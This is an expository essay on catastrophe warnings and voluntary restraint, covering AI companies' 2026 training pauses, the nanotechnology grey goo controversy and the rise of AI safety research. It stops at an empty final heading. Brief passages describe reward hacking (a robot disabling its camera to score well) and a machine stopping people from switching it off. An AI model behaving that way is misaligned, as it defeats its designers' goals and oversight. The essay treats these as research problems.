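# Catastrophe warnings and voluntary restraint in emerging AI research

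## What a catastrophe warning is and what counts as voluntary restraint

In several young sciences, some researchers have warned that their work could end in catastrophe and have asked their colleagues to hold back. This is happening in AI research in late 2026. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that train the most capable AI models, all asked for strict limits on 30 November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar appeal in September. No new laws had followed in the eleven weeks between, according to the full column, which appears in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The companies slowed down voluntarily in 2026, and they can end their slowdowns when they like. Biologists, physicists and cryptographers have also had to ask whether this kind of restraint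 holds and whether it makes anyone safer.

### Warnings and risk assessments

A catastrophe warning is a statement that a line of research could cause a disaster far beyond the laboratory. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), an essay on the history of such warnings, lists what the effective ones have in common. They present the threat as vivid, urgent and neglected, with damage that would cross borders, and they come from people with privileged knowledge, often gained by helping to build the technology. The essay's model is the letter of 2 August 1939, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction and a new type of bomb might be near.

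Einstein asked Roosevelt to support faster experiments rather than asking physicists to hold back. On the essay's account, his letter set off the process that produced the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. A warning is therefore different from a call for restraint. A warning can speed up the work if those who hear it conclude that their only defence is to have the technology first. It can also have no effect, because, the essay suggests, there have been so many warnings since 1945 that people risk going numb to them.

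A field has acquired a *catastrophic-hazard framing* when outsiders hear about it mainly through warnings of the largest disaster it might cause, by accident or by misuse. The framing comes from emphasis, so every sentence in such an account can be true. For example, a newspaper article frames AI this way if it introduces AI as the technology that might end humanity and does not mention its medical uses until the twentieth paragraph.

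In a risk assessment, by contrast, the assessor lists the possible harms, estimates the likelihood and size of each, and compares them with one another, with the benefits, and with the harm of leaving the work undone. The simplest method multiplies probability by size. For example, a hypothetical research programme might carry a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills a million people, and a 1-in-10 chance each year of an industrial accident that kills 2,000. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year from the epidemic and 200 from the accident. An assessor who goes by expected deaths will worry more about the accident, while a catastrophic-hazard framing of the same programme will focus on the epidemic, perhaps exclusively.

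The framing is partly justified. People may reasonably give extra weight to a disaster from which a society could not recover, and a figure such as 1 in 10,000 for something that has never happened may be little better than a guess. But without at least a rough estimate, nobody can judge how much restraint a danger justifies or what delay is worth.

A warning can include a number and still not be an assessment. Technology and Society's essay repeats Amodei's September 2025 remark that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. The remark doesn't specify what counts as badly, over what period, or given which precautions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. The two statements are compatible if the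 25% was based on a forecast of what people would choose. But a researcher deciding whether to hold back can only use a conditional estimate of how likely the disaster is with and without a given precaution.

### Accident and misuse

An accident is a harm that nobody intended, such as the escape of a microbe from a laboratory or the loss of control over an AI system. Misuse is the deliberate use of research to cause harm. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) lists the two as separate risks of AI, with loss of control in one group and cyberattacks and bioterrorism in the other.

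The distinction matters because the remedies differ. In the November essay, Amodei writes that the chance of misuse depends on the safeguards developers install and how they test them. The chance of losing control, he writes, depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Similarly, in biology, sealed rooms and trained staff guard against a leak but do not prevent a stranger from reading the published method and repeating it elsewhere.

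The remedies for accidents and misuse sometimes conflict. Openness tends to reduce accidents, since more people can inspect the work and find its faults, but it also gives the method to anyone who wants to do harm. Responding to a warning about accidents with secrecy, or to a warning about misuse with full disclosure, may therefore increase the danger. A warning that doesn't distinguish accidents from misuse ("this research could kill millions") gives colleagues very little idea of what to do next.

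One pause can guard against both misuse and accidents if developers use the time to work on both. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei explains why Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Better security mostly protects against misuse by thieves, while better alignment mostly prevents accidents.

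Some harms fit neither heading. Amodei's September list also includes serious economic disruption, which could happen even if AI systems work as intended and customers use them lawfully, so better security and testing would not prevent it.

### Four forms of restraint

*Voluntary restraint* means holding back from work that one could do and may lawfully do. A laboratory that has run out of money is not showing restraint, and neither is one that obeys a statute. Restraint of this kind has taken four main forms:

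- Pausing experiments: biologists stopped some genetic engineering experiments ahead of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where they discussed how to make them safe.
- Withholding results: Anthropic kept its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, according to a post by Amodei that Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog article, cites.
- Refusing to build a thing at all: in December 2024 scientists urged their own community never to create mirror life, organisms made of mirror-image molecules, an episode that Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* contrasts with the conduct of AI developers.
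- Company pledges: Anthropic says it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported.

A *moratorium* is an agreed pause on a named class of work that ends on a set date or once the parties have met a condition. Everyone expects the work to resume, and the dispute is about when. Anthropic's delay of its next model was a pause but not a moratorium, because one company made the decision alone. A *red line* marks something that a community agrees not to make unless strong evidence of safety appears, and the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to start.

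Some statements sound like red lines but are weaker. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI says it would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. That rules out a way of building superintelligence, but the rest of the statement calls for continued progress under shared safety standards, so it counts as a pledge.

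*Publication restraint* means doing the work but withholding or delaying its results, data or models. It does not reduce the danger of an accident during the research. A *guideline* is a written rule for doing risky work more safely, with no legal force of its own. It restricts researchers the least of all these measures because it changes only how they do the work, so those who would refuse a moratorium will often accept a guideline.

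A *defector* is an actor who goes ahead with work that others hold back from. The term need not imply blame, since a defector may never have agreed to hold back or may sincerely think the warning is false. Disagreeing with a call for restraint does not by itself make an actor a defector. Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown of AI even though Meta had held back its own Muse model for months. He argued that companies already have strong commercial and legal incentives to make their systems safe. Meta would become a defector if its rivals stopped some class of work and Meta continued it. The case also shows that voluntary restraint can be hard to identify, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a company delayed a product for the public's sake or because the product was not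 ready.

### How a norm binds without law

A *community norm* is an expectation that researchers enforce among themselves through reputation, peer review, hiring and funding. It has force because scientists depend on one another. Colleagues can stop collaborating with someone who ignores the norm. Journals can refuse the paper, and because an unpublished experiment earns little credit, the risk of refusal can deter a researcher from starting it. Funders can reject the next grant application, and universities can decline to hire or promote. Together, these penalties can harm a young researcher more than a modest fine would, even though no court is involved.

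The pressure works only on people who need those things. A company that pays for its own research and announces the results on its own website can do without journals and grants. It still needs staff, customers and investors, and Amodei claims that norms spread among AI companies through these groups. He writes that he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that "almost without fail" those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is plausible because skilled AI researchers are scarce, but the evidence is one executive's account of his own firm's influence, and a company can take an interest in a practice without adopting it.

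A guideline stops being voluntary when somebody gains the power to withhold money or impose a penalty for breaking it, so the same guideline can be voluntary for one laboratory and binding on another. Suppose a society of microbiologists publishes a guideline on sealed cabinets. While it is only advice, a laboratory that ignores it risks its reputation. If the main public funder then writes the guideline into its grant terms, following it becomes a condition of funding for the laboratories it supports, but a privately funded laboratory may still ignore it. If the legislature later passes the same text as law, it binds both kinds of laboratory but not laboratories abroad. Compliance after the grant terms change is therefore poor evidence of how well the guideline worked as advice alone.

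A voluntary pledge can also have legal consequences. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of its next model in the prospectus for its share offering, where a false statement carries legal risk. The company had no legal duty to delay the model, but it did have a duty to tell investors the truth about the delay. Companies can also change their conduct because they expect a law. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Democratic victories in the American midterm elections have made AI safety legislation more likely, and a company that adopts a rule at such a time may be preparing for the law or trying to shape it. Amodei himself does not think pledges are enough, and Ya Libnan's reprint quotes him as writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

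### Three tests of success

People who call a past episode of restraint a success may mean that researchers complied, that the restraint lowered the danger, or that it lasted. An episode can meet any one of these criteria and fail the other two.

Compliance is the easiest to define, though outsiders may not be able to check it. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for the training it delayed, or will see when that training begins. The companies have the same difficulty with one another. OpenAI, which paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, writes in its November statement that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

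To judge how restraint affected the danger, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Even full compliance may not reduce the danger, as a hypothetical case shows. Twenty laboratories each run ten experiments a year on a dangerous microbe, and each experiment carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of an escape. The laboratories agree to a one-year moratorium, and all twenty keep it. The next year, they run the postponed experiments along with the ones already planned, 400 in all, in the same rooms with the same equipment. The expected number of escapes over the two years is 400 divided by 10,000, or 0.04, the same as with no moratorium, so the moratorium postponed the risk without reducing it. If the laboratories had used the idle year to halve the chance of escape per experiment, the expected number would have been 0.02.

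Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled Anthropic's six-week delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks the model slightly understates this effect. The estimate depends on his assumptions about AI progress, and it excludes any benefit from improving security or alignment during the six weeks. Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is referring to how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its competitors, which can be a lot even if the delay adds little safety.

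Partial compliance with a moratorium can still reduce the risk of an accident, but it may not prevent misuse. If two of the twenty laboratories defect, the total number of experiments that year falls from 200 to 20, and the chance of an escape falls by about nine-tenths. But if the danger is a recipe that a malicious reader could follow, and the two defectors publish it, the other eighteen laboratories protect nobody by withholding it.

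How long restraint must last depends on its form. A moratorium can end after a year and be a full success if it has reached its end date or met its condition for ending. A pledge has to hold even when keeping it becomes a disadvantage, which for a company may be when a rival releases a better model. A red line has to hold for as long as anyone is able to cross it, and the number of people able to do so usually grows as equipment gets cheaper and methods spread.

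## How warnings of runaway machines reshaped nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the study and manufacture of things between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. The engineer K. Eric Drexler brought the word to the public in 1986 with *Engines of Creation*, which described how the technology could bring abundance and cure diseases, but also how it could end life on Earth. Nobody has ever built the machine that worried him, but his warning still changed the field. It attracted recruits and publicity, but it also worried scientists who depended on public money and gave them a reason to push Drexler and his allies out.

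### Assemblers and grey goo

Drexler's central idea was the *molecular assembler*, a proposed device that would guide chemical reactions by holding reactive molecules in exact positions. Living cells already contain molecular machines that build other molecular machines, and in 1977 Drexler began to think about what engineers could do with artificial ones. *Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011), a sociological history of the field, reports that in 1979 he came across a largely forgotten 1959 speech by the physicist Richard Feynman about manipulating matter atom by atom. Drexler presented the speech as the first statement of his own idea, and the connection gave him credibility.

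A single assembler could handle only tiny amounts of matter, so making anything useful would take vast numbers of them. Drexler proposed that assemblers build more assemblers. If every device copied itself once an hour, one device would become about 17 million after a day and about 280 trillion after two days, provided that none broke and the raw material lasted. In a sealed factory, an engineer could stop the process by cutting off the supply. If the machines escaped and could feed on living matter, the result might be what is called *grey goo*. Drexler imagined artificial bacteria that would spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days." In an essay on the Foresight Institute's website, Robert Freitas preferred the term "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the whole environment.

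Drexler thought nanotechnology was inevitable, so he did not ask his colleagues to stop developing it. He proposed defending against runaway machines with a kind of artificial immune system for the biosphere. Like Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, his warning was partly an argument for developing the technology before others did. He also co-founded the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that aims to prepare society for advanced technologies.

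The chemist Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering a new form of carbon, became Drexler's best-known critic. In letters introduced by Baum (2003) in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Smalley told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his work in nanotechnology. The wider public took less notice. Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), in *Too Little, Too Late?*, counted only 183 mentions of "nanotechnology" in the popular press in 1999, mostly in articles about laboratory breakthroughs and technical possibilities.

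### Joy's call for relinquishment

In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought Drexler's scenario to a much larger audience with an essay in the magazine *Wired*. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) treated robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology as one problem because all three could produce things that copy themselves. Joy thought individuals and small groups could cause mass destruction with these technologies because they would require only knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information.

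Joy had known about grey goo for years, but physicists had persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. He changed his mind in 1999, when one of them told him that electronic components made from single molecules had become practical. He concluded that the breakthrough needed to build assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, but it had not happened by 2020.

Joy proposed *relinquishment*, limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He reached this position by ruling out the alternatives, because Drexler's artificial immune system might itself attack the biosphere and escaping into space would raise the question of who was responsible for the people left behind. As precedents, he cited the American decision to give up biological weapons and the later treaties against biological and chemical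 weapons. He expected relinquishment to need inspections on an unprecedented scale, which companies would resist to protect their secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report violations.

Relinquishment resembles a red line, but Joy applied it to knowledge and did not specify which experiments it ruled out. A chemist who agreed with the whole essay would still not have known what to stop doing. Joy also moved between the risk of a simple laboratory accident and the risk of misuse by terrorists, who could aim a weapon at one region or genetic group.

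Joy's essay received broad coverage, including in the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. Press mentions of nanotechnology rose to 423 in 2000 and exceeded 1,750 by 2003. By then, Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a nanotechnological catastrophe, had become a bestseller. The essay does not account for the whole increase, because the American government started a large research programme the year it appeared. Bennett and Sarewitz consider the essay perhaps as important a stimulus as the programme.

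Scientists gave two main replies to Joy. Some said self-copying nanobots were impossible, so there was nothing to relinquish. Others said nobody could stop the advance of knowledge, so society would have to manage the consequences. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 1998 conversation with Joy had set off Joy's anxiety, took the second position. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) called the developments inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

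### What the government chose to fund

President Clinton announced the American programme, the National Nanotechnology Initiative, in 2000. Its annual budget grew from an initial $270 million to $961 million in 2004. A 1999 promotional brochure had promised "unprecedented control over the material world". Bennett and Sarewitz note that Joy's essay appeared only months after the programme's unveiling.

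Scientists in the programme defined nanotechnology by size, while Drexler had defined it by what a machine could do. The choice of definition affected funding, because hardly anyone was yet doing nanotechnology by Drexler's definition, whereas the definition by size included physicists, chemists and materials scientists who already worked at that scale. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, remarked that most of chemistry would qualify by size alone. The number of scientific papers with "nano" in the title rose from 378 in 1990 to 1,677 in 1991 and reached 23,015 in 2003, partly because scientists relabelled existing research to suit the funding. The physicist Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, argues that nanotechnology should not count as the emergence of a new scientific field.

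Molecular manufacturing, Drexler's later name for building with assemblers, did not benefit. According to *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003), a notice on KurzweilAI, a website sympathetic to Drexler, national policy excluded it. Bennett and Sarewitz, who had no such allegiance, report that both Smalley and Mihail Roco, the initiative's director, were highly antagonistic to Drexler's ideas. Yet those ideas may have helped win support for the programme. The New Atlantis (2004) claimed that when lawmakers discussed the industrial potential of nanotechnology, they were thinking of molecular manufacturing, not products such as stain-free trousers.

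### The exchange between Drexler and Smalley

Smalley set out his scientific objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He pictured an assembler as a robot with tiny fingers that pick up atoms and put them in place. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, he argued, the fingers needed for a reaction would not all fit (the "fat fingers" problem), and the atoms they carried would stick to them (the "sticky fingers" problem). Drexler replied in an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed with three further letters in December 2003.

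Drexler wrote that none of his designs had such fingers. He said an assembler would bring together whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, as an enzyme or a ribosome, the cell's protein-building machine, does. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water and cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler meant enzyme-like tools that worked without water, Smalley argued, he was relying on a chemistry that nobody had discovered.

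Drexler then said that his "nanofactories" would contain no enzymes, living cells or roaming swarms of nanobots. Computers would direct conveyors and positioning devices, and the machinery would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until the right moment. In the last letter, Smalley granted that a robot arm could push two molecules into reacting, but said they would usually react in the wrong way. The surrounding atoms have to guide a reaction along a particular path, so in his view the arm would need something very like an enzyme at its tip, which would again need a liquid to work in.

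Drexler and Smalley disagreed mainly about how much control over a reaction an engineer gains from controlling position alone. Drexler relied on the analysis in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, and Smalley on general knowledge of how reactions behave. Neither had an experiment that could settle the question, and Drexler's request for an independent scientific review was sensible. The New Atlantis wrote that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology, but nobody had built an assembler either.

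Smalley and Drexler also disagreed about public fear of nanotechnology. Smalley described a talk he gave to about 700 school pupils near Houston, who had written essays beforehand. Nearly half of the 30 essays he read assumed that self-copying nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Drexler thought false reassurance was the greater danger, because it would fail and expose scientists to a backlash. He wanted a larger research effort, and compared a failure to develop molecular manufacturing to unilateral disarmament. Although Smalley rejected Drexler's warning, both men supported public funding for nanotechnology.

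### How scientists drew the boundary

Sociologists use the term *boundary work* for scientists' efforts to settle who and what counts as part of their field, and therefore who may speak for it. Granqvist and Laurila used interviews, newsletters, congressional hearings and news stories to study how the boundary of nanotechnology changed between 1986 and 2005. At first, Drexler and other futurists largely defined the field for the public. During the 1990s their ideas spread through popular culture, and scientists grew interested in the ideas' political uses. From 2000 scientists began calling existing research nanotechnology and pushed the futurists to the margins.

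While there was little money to share, people moved easily between the futurists and the scientists. Smalley gave a keynote at a Foresight conference in 1995. In 1998 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic research outside medicine, co-sponsored a forum held alongside another Foresight conference. In June 1999 Smalley and Drexler's ally Ralph Merkle both testified at a congressional hearing on nanoscience. Granqvist and Laurila treat the 2003 letters as a critical moment in the futurists' exclusion from science. By then the futurists had also adapted, playing down self-copying machines and stressing the benefits.

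Bennett and Sarewitz suspect that scientists were so hostile to Drexler's programme because they feared relinquishment. If runaway replication were possible, there would be a strong case for abandoning some research. In their account, most scientists found that unthinkable, so they had to declare replication impossible. Bennett and Sarewitz admit that they are speculating, and their explanation is probably incomplete, because *Scientific American* had published a highly critical article on the programme in 1996, four years before Joy's essay. Smalley's chemistry could also be right whatever his motives were.

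Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, argue that science magazines other than research journals sharpened the dispute by reducing a complex set of uncertainties to two irreconcilable positions, which attracted readers and influenced policy. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, urge AI researchers not to repeat this split. They say the two sides missed an opportunity to press together for responsible development.

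The *sociology of expectations*, which studies how claims about the future affect the present, helps explain why scientists could not simply ignore Drexler. A promise can attract money and staff years before anyone can test it, and a claim that a technology is inevitable can help make it so if governments believe it and fund the work. Drexler's promise and his warning both depended on assemblers being extremely powerful, so scientists who used the promise to generate excitement had trouble avoiding the fear. Granqvist and Laurila conclude that by using a concept already familiar from popular culture, scientists exposed their field to outside intervention and weakened their control over its boundary.

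### Drexler's revision

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in their paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" that molecular manufacturing does not need self-copying machines, because a factory of specialised tools could do the job more simply and efficiently. A runaway replicator was still physically possible, but it would be difficult to engineer and give a manufacturer no advantage. The press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), presented the argument as an admission.

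Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the grey goo scenario an "obsolete distraction" and said the chief danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technology in a competitive world. His main concern had moved from accident to misuse. In hindsight, he said, he would still have described the risks in 1986, but under a duller name than "grey goo". He would also have talked about desktop factories sooner, so that people pictured a bulky machine no more mobile than a printer.

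By his account, researchers studying molecular manufacturing had begun to abandon small self-copying systems more than a decade earlier. Joy and Crichton had therefore alarmed the public about a design that its proponents were already giving up. But two years later, Jacobstein still thought that a determined and sophisticated terrorist group could, with considerable difficulty, engineer replicators able to spread in nature.

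### Voluntary guidelines and a proposed moratorium

The Foresight Institute tried to turn its concern into rules. In February 1999 it co-sponsored a workshop in Monterey, California, where Drexler, Merkle and ten others agreed on draft guidelines. Under the June 2000 version, developers were not to make artificial replicators that could copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Jacobstein, who wrote later versions, described two ways to meet such a condition. A machine could depend on an encrypted broadcast for its instructions instead of carrying them, or it could need a fuel that does not exist in nature. At a discussion in May 2000, Joy suggested requiring developers to carry insurance.

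From version 4 of the guidelines, researchers, companies and governments could score their own compliance from 0 to 5. Nobody checked the scores or penalised low ones. The institute wanted research sponsors to adopt the guidelines, but Jacobstein concedes that explicit discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation "made acceptance difficult." In his history of the project, he describes workshops, reviews and presentations but names no laboratory that changed an experiment.

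The ban on releasing free-living replicators also required no change in laboratory work, because no laboratory in 2000 could make one. By contrast, when biologists wrote rules for genetic engineering in the 1970s, they could already do the experiments those rules covered.

The ETC Group, an activist organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified crops, wanted restraint to be compulsory. Its director had asked in 1999 who would profit from nanotechnology and what its environmental and health risks were. In its 2003 report, *The Big Down*, the group called on governments to declare a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. The proposal was directed mainly at products already close to the market. No government imposed one, and American research spending kept rising. There is no evidence that either the Foresight guidelines or the ETC Group's campaign led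 any laboratory to change or stop its work.

### Whether alarm discredited caution or paid for it

The extreme scenario may have discredited useful caution. Drexler himself writes that denial and polarisation hindered both research and discussion. Alternatively, public alarm may have helped by winning money for research on ordinary hazards, such as the possible toxicity of inhaled nanoparticles.

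The first reading fits what happened to molecular manufacturing. After the initial attention to Joy's essay, scientific criticism kept his and Drexler's scenario out of most mainstream discussion of nanotechnology's social effects, and left little room to discuss the deliberate misuse that Drexler came to regard as the main danger. But caution about existing materials survived. In 2003 Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which required attention to ethical, legal and environmental concerns, and in 2006 Jacobstein described the toxicology of nanomaterials as an early priority.

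The dates don't fit the second reading well. The ETC Group's director raised health and environmental risks a year before Joy's essay. In 1999 a presidential committee that Joy co-chaired recommended research on the social and economic effects of information technology, and the nanotechnology initiative promised similar studies from the start, following the example of the Human Genome Project. The alarm more plausibly influenced the 2003 Act. Before it passed, a House committee heard from Kurzweil and from Christine Peterson, the Foresight Institute's president. Bennett and Sarewitz see the Act's social provisions as a response to the debate that began around the time of Joy's essay, but they also found more ordinary causes, such as a Democratic representative trading her support for a clause on public participation.

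The sums were small as well. In the initiative's first four years, the NSF committed about $10 million to research on social implications, less than 0.4 per cent of the roughly $2.7 billion the government spent on the whole programme. The Human Genome Project had to spend 5 per cent on such work; the same share of the nanotechnology budget would have been $135 million. In August 2004 the NSF invited bids for a research centre on nanotechnology in society, worth about $2.6 million a year for five years.

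This money was for social and ethical studies, so it is not evidence of whether fear of grey goo led to any funding for toxicology. In an article he co-wrote for The Conversation, Andrew Maynard, who co-chaired the government's working group on environmental and health implications, describes a different motive. People in the field had seen the public reject genetically modified crops and feared it would reject nanotechnology too. He lists grey goo among the worries of the time, but says that many of the risks under study were less speculative. Maynard is describing his own work as a success, but his account is consistent with the dates.

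Nanotechnology's annual budget more than tripled between 2000 and 2004, despite Smalley's fear that the field would lose its funding over talk of catastrophe. His campaign against Drexler may have helped protect that funding, but the budget might have grown just as fast without the campaign, because Congress was enthusiastic about the technology and several members were willing to listen to the futurists.

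## How warnings of catastrophe shaped AI research

Nanotechnologists pushed the people who had warned of disaster to the margins of their field. In AI, some of the people who took such warnings most seriously founded companies that now lead the field, and others built a research speciality around preventing disaster. The two fields differed partly because Drexler's critics ran the government programme that funded nanotechnology, whereas AI researchers who worried about catastrophe found private donors and investors.

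### Early writing on superintelligence

*Superintelligence* is intelligence far beyond that of the most capable people in almost every field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good explained in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" how it might come about. An ultraintelligent machine, which would outdo people at every intellectual task, could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one again. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be the last invention people would need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge was more pessimistic, predicting in his 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity" that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that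 the human era would end soon afterwards.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, points out that serious writers on the subject reject the hostile robots of film and worry instead about machines that are indifferent to people. To reach a badly chosen goal, a capable machine might take resources that people need or stop them from switching it off, which would be an accident rather than misuse.

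Few academic computer scientists worked on the problem at first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, set up the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, but within a few years he shifted its focus to the dangers. Eden organised a conference track on the subject in 2009 and found that writers disagreed about what would cause a "singularity", when it would happen and whether it would involve machines or enhanced humans. Critics often responded with ridicule. Some spoke of a "rapture of the nerds", and an American think tank called the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk "fear-mongering luddites". Eden complains that such attacks denied the debate legitimacy. They resemble the boundary work against Drexler. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already brought the argument to a much wider public with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*,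 which Musk and others recommended.

### The 2015 letter and its grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence". The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others had started the charity the year before. Thousands of people eventually signed the letter, including Hawking, Musk and the three founders of DeepMind. They asked for more research on making AI systems do what people want. An attached document listed possible topics, from unemployment and legal liability to keeping control of a superintelligent machine.

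The letter was a request for funding more than a call for restraint. It did not mention extinction or ask anyone to stop work, so a computer scientist could sign it without accepting Good's or Vinge's predictions. Musk gave FLI $10 million that month, and in July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, averaging roughly $190,000 each. The grants were small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that Google had reportedly paid for DeepMind in 2014, but they gave university researchers a reason to take up a subject that many of their colleagues considered eccentric.

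In June 2016 Dario Amodei, then at Google, and five co-authors turned the worry into problems that machine-learning researchers could study. Their paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", was about accidents. One of its problems was *reward hacking*, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever it sees no mess might switch off its own camera. Researchers could study this problem using small existing systems, whereas nobody could experiment on Drexler's assemblers.

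### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 FLI held an invitation-only conference at Asilomar in California, where the biologists had met in 1975. The conference produced the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 voluntary statements about research, ethics and long-term issues. FLI included only statements that at least 90 per cent of the participants supported. The principles include cooperation among developers to avoid cutting corners on safety, and strict control of AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves. The signatories included Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI.

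Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, describe the principles as among the first public ones for AI and say they influenced later frameworks. They also find many of the principles vague, such as the call for "healthy" exchange between researchers and policy-makers, which doesn't explain what that means. Blue and Hogan's deeper objection is that an invited group of researchers and entrepreneurs, some of whom stood to profit from AI, decided which questions the public would discuss.

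Compliance is also impossible to judge because the principles do not specify what counts as cutting a corner or which controls are strict enough. Nobody had the job of checking. Unlike the biologists, FLI wrote its principles first and called for a pause six years later, in March 2023.

### AI safety as a research community

By then AI safety had its own funders, meeting places and careers. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues trace the field to overlapping groups interested in existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse), the distant future, and *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources. They examined four activities that held the community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, technical research, and prize competitions.

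These activities reinforced one another. A student might come across the argument on a forum, take advice from a careers charity, win an essay prize and then get a grant or a job from someone who had read the essay. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that the community produced its knowledge and recruited its members through the same channels. That should make outsiders cautious about treating members' agreement as independent confirmation. The criticism applies to some extent to any small speciality, however, and it does not show that the members are wrong.

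The community also became closely tied to the companies whose work worried it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years and received a seat on the board. Tallinn invested in DeepMind and later led Anthropic's first large funding round. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic hired many of the community's technical researchers, who wanted access to the most capable models. A community norm of restraint would therefore be harder to enforce, because it would bind some of the community's main employers. A safety researcher at one of these companies can press for caution internally, but may find it harder to call for the company to stop.

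### Why the founders started their companies

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, told an interviewer on the forum LessWrong in 2011 that AI was "my number one risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. But DeepMind's stated ambition was to "solve intelligence" and use the result to solve other problems. Legg's remark shows that he feared the technology while he was building it, but not that fear led him to start the company.

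The evidence for OpenAI is more direct. In February 2015 Sam Altman, later its chief executive, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." That May he emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI launched as a non-profit in December 2015, promising to advance AI for the benefit of humanity without needing to earn a financial return.

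Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In "Core Views on AI Safety", published in March 2023, the company argued that safety researchers needed to work on the most capable models because some dangers might not appear in smaller ones. Such models are expensive, so on this reasoning an organisation devoted to safety also had to build and sell powerful AI.

Altman and Amodei thus concluded, much as Einstein had in 1939, that if others were going to build a dangerous technology, it was better to build it first or at least keep up. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, sees the same pattern in the rivalry between Altman, Amodei and Musk. In his view, each sincerely believes the world would be better off if his own company won, and each distrusts the others. Cowen writes that all three worry about safety but worry more about losing the race.

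### Whether the warnings sped up the field

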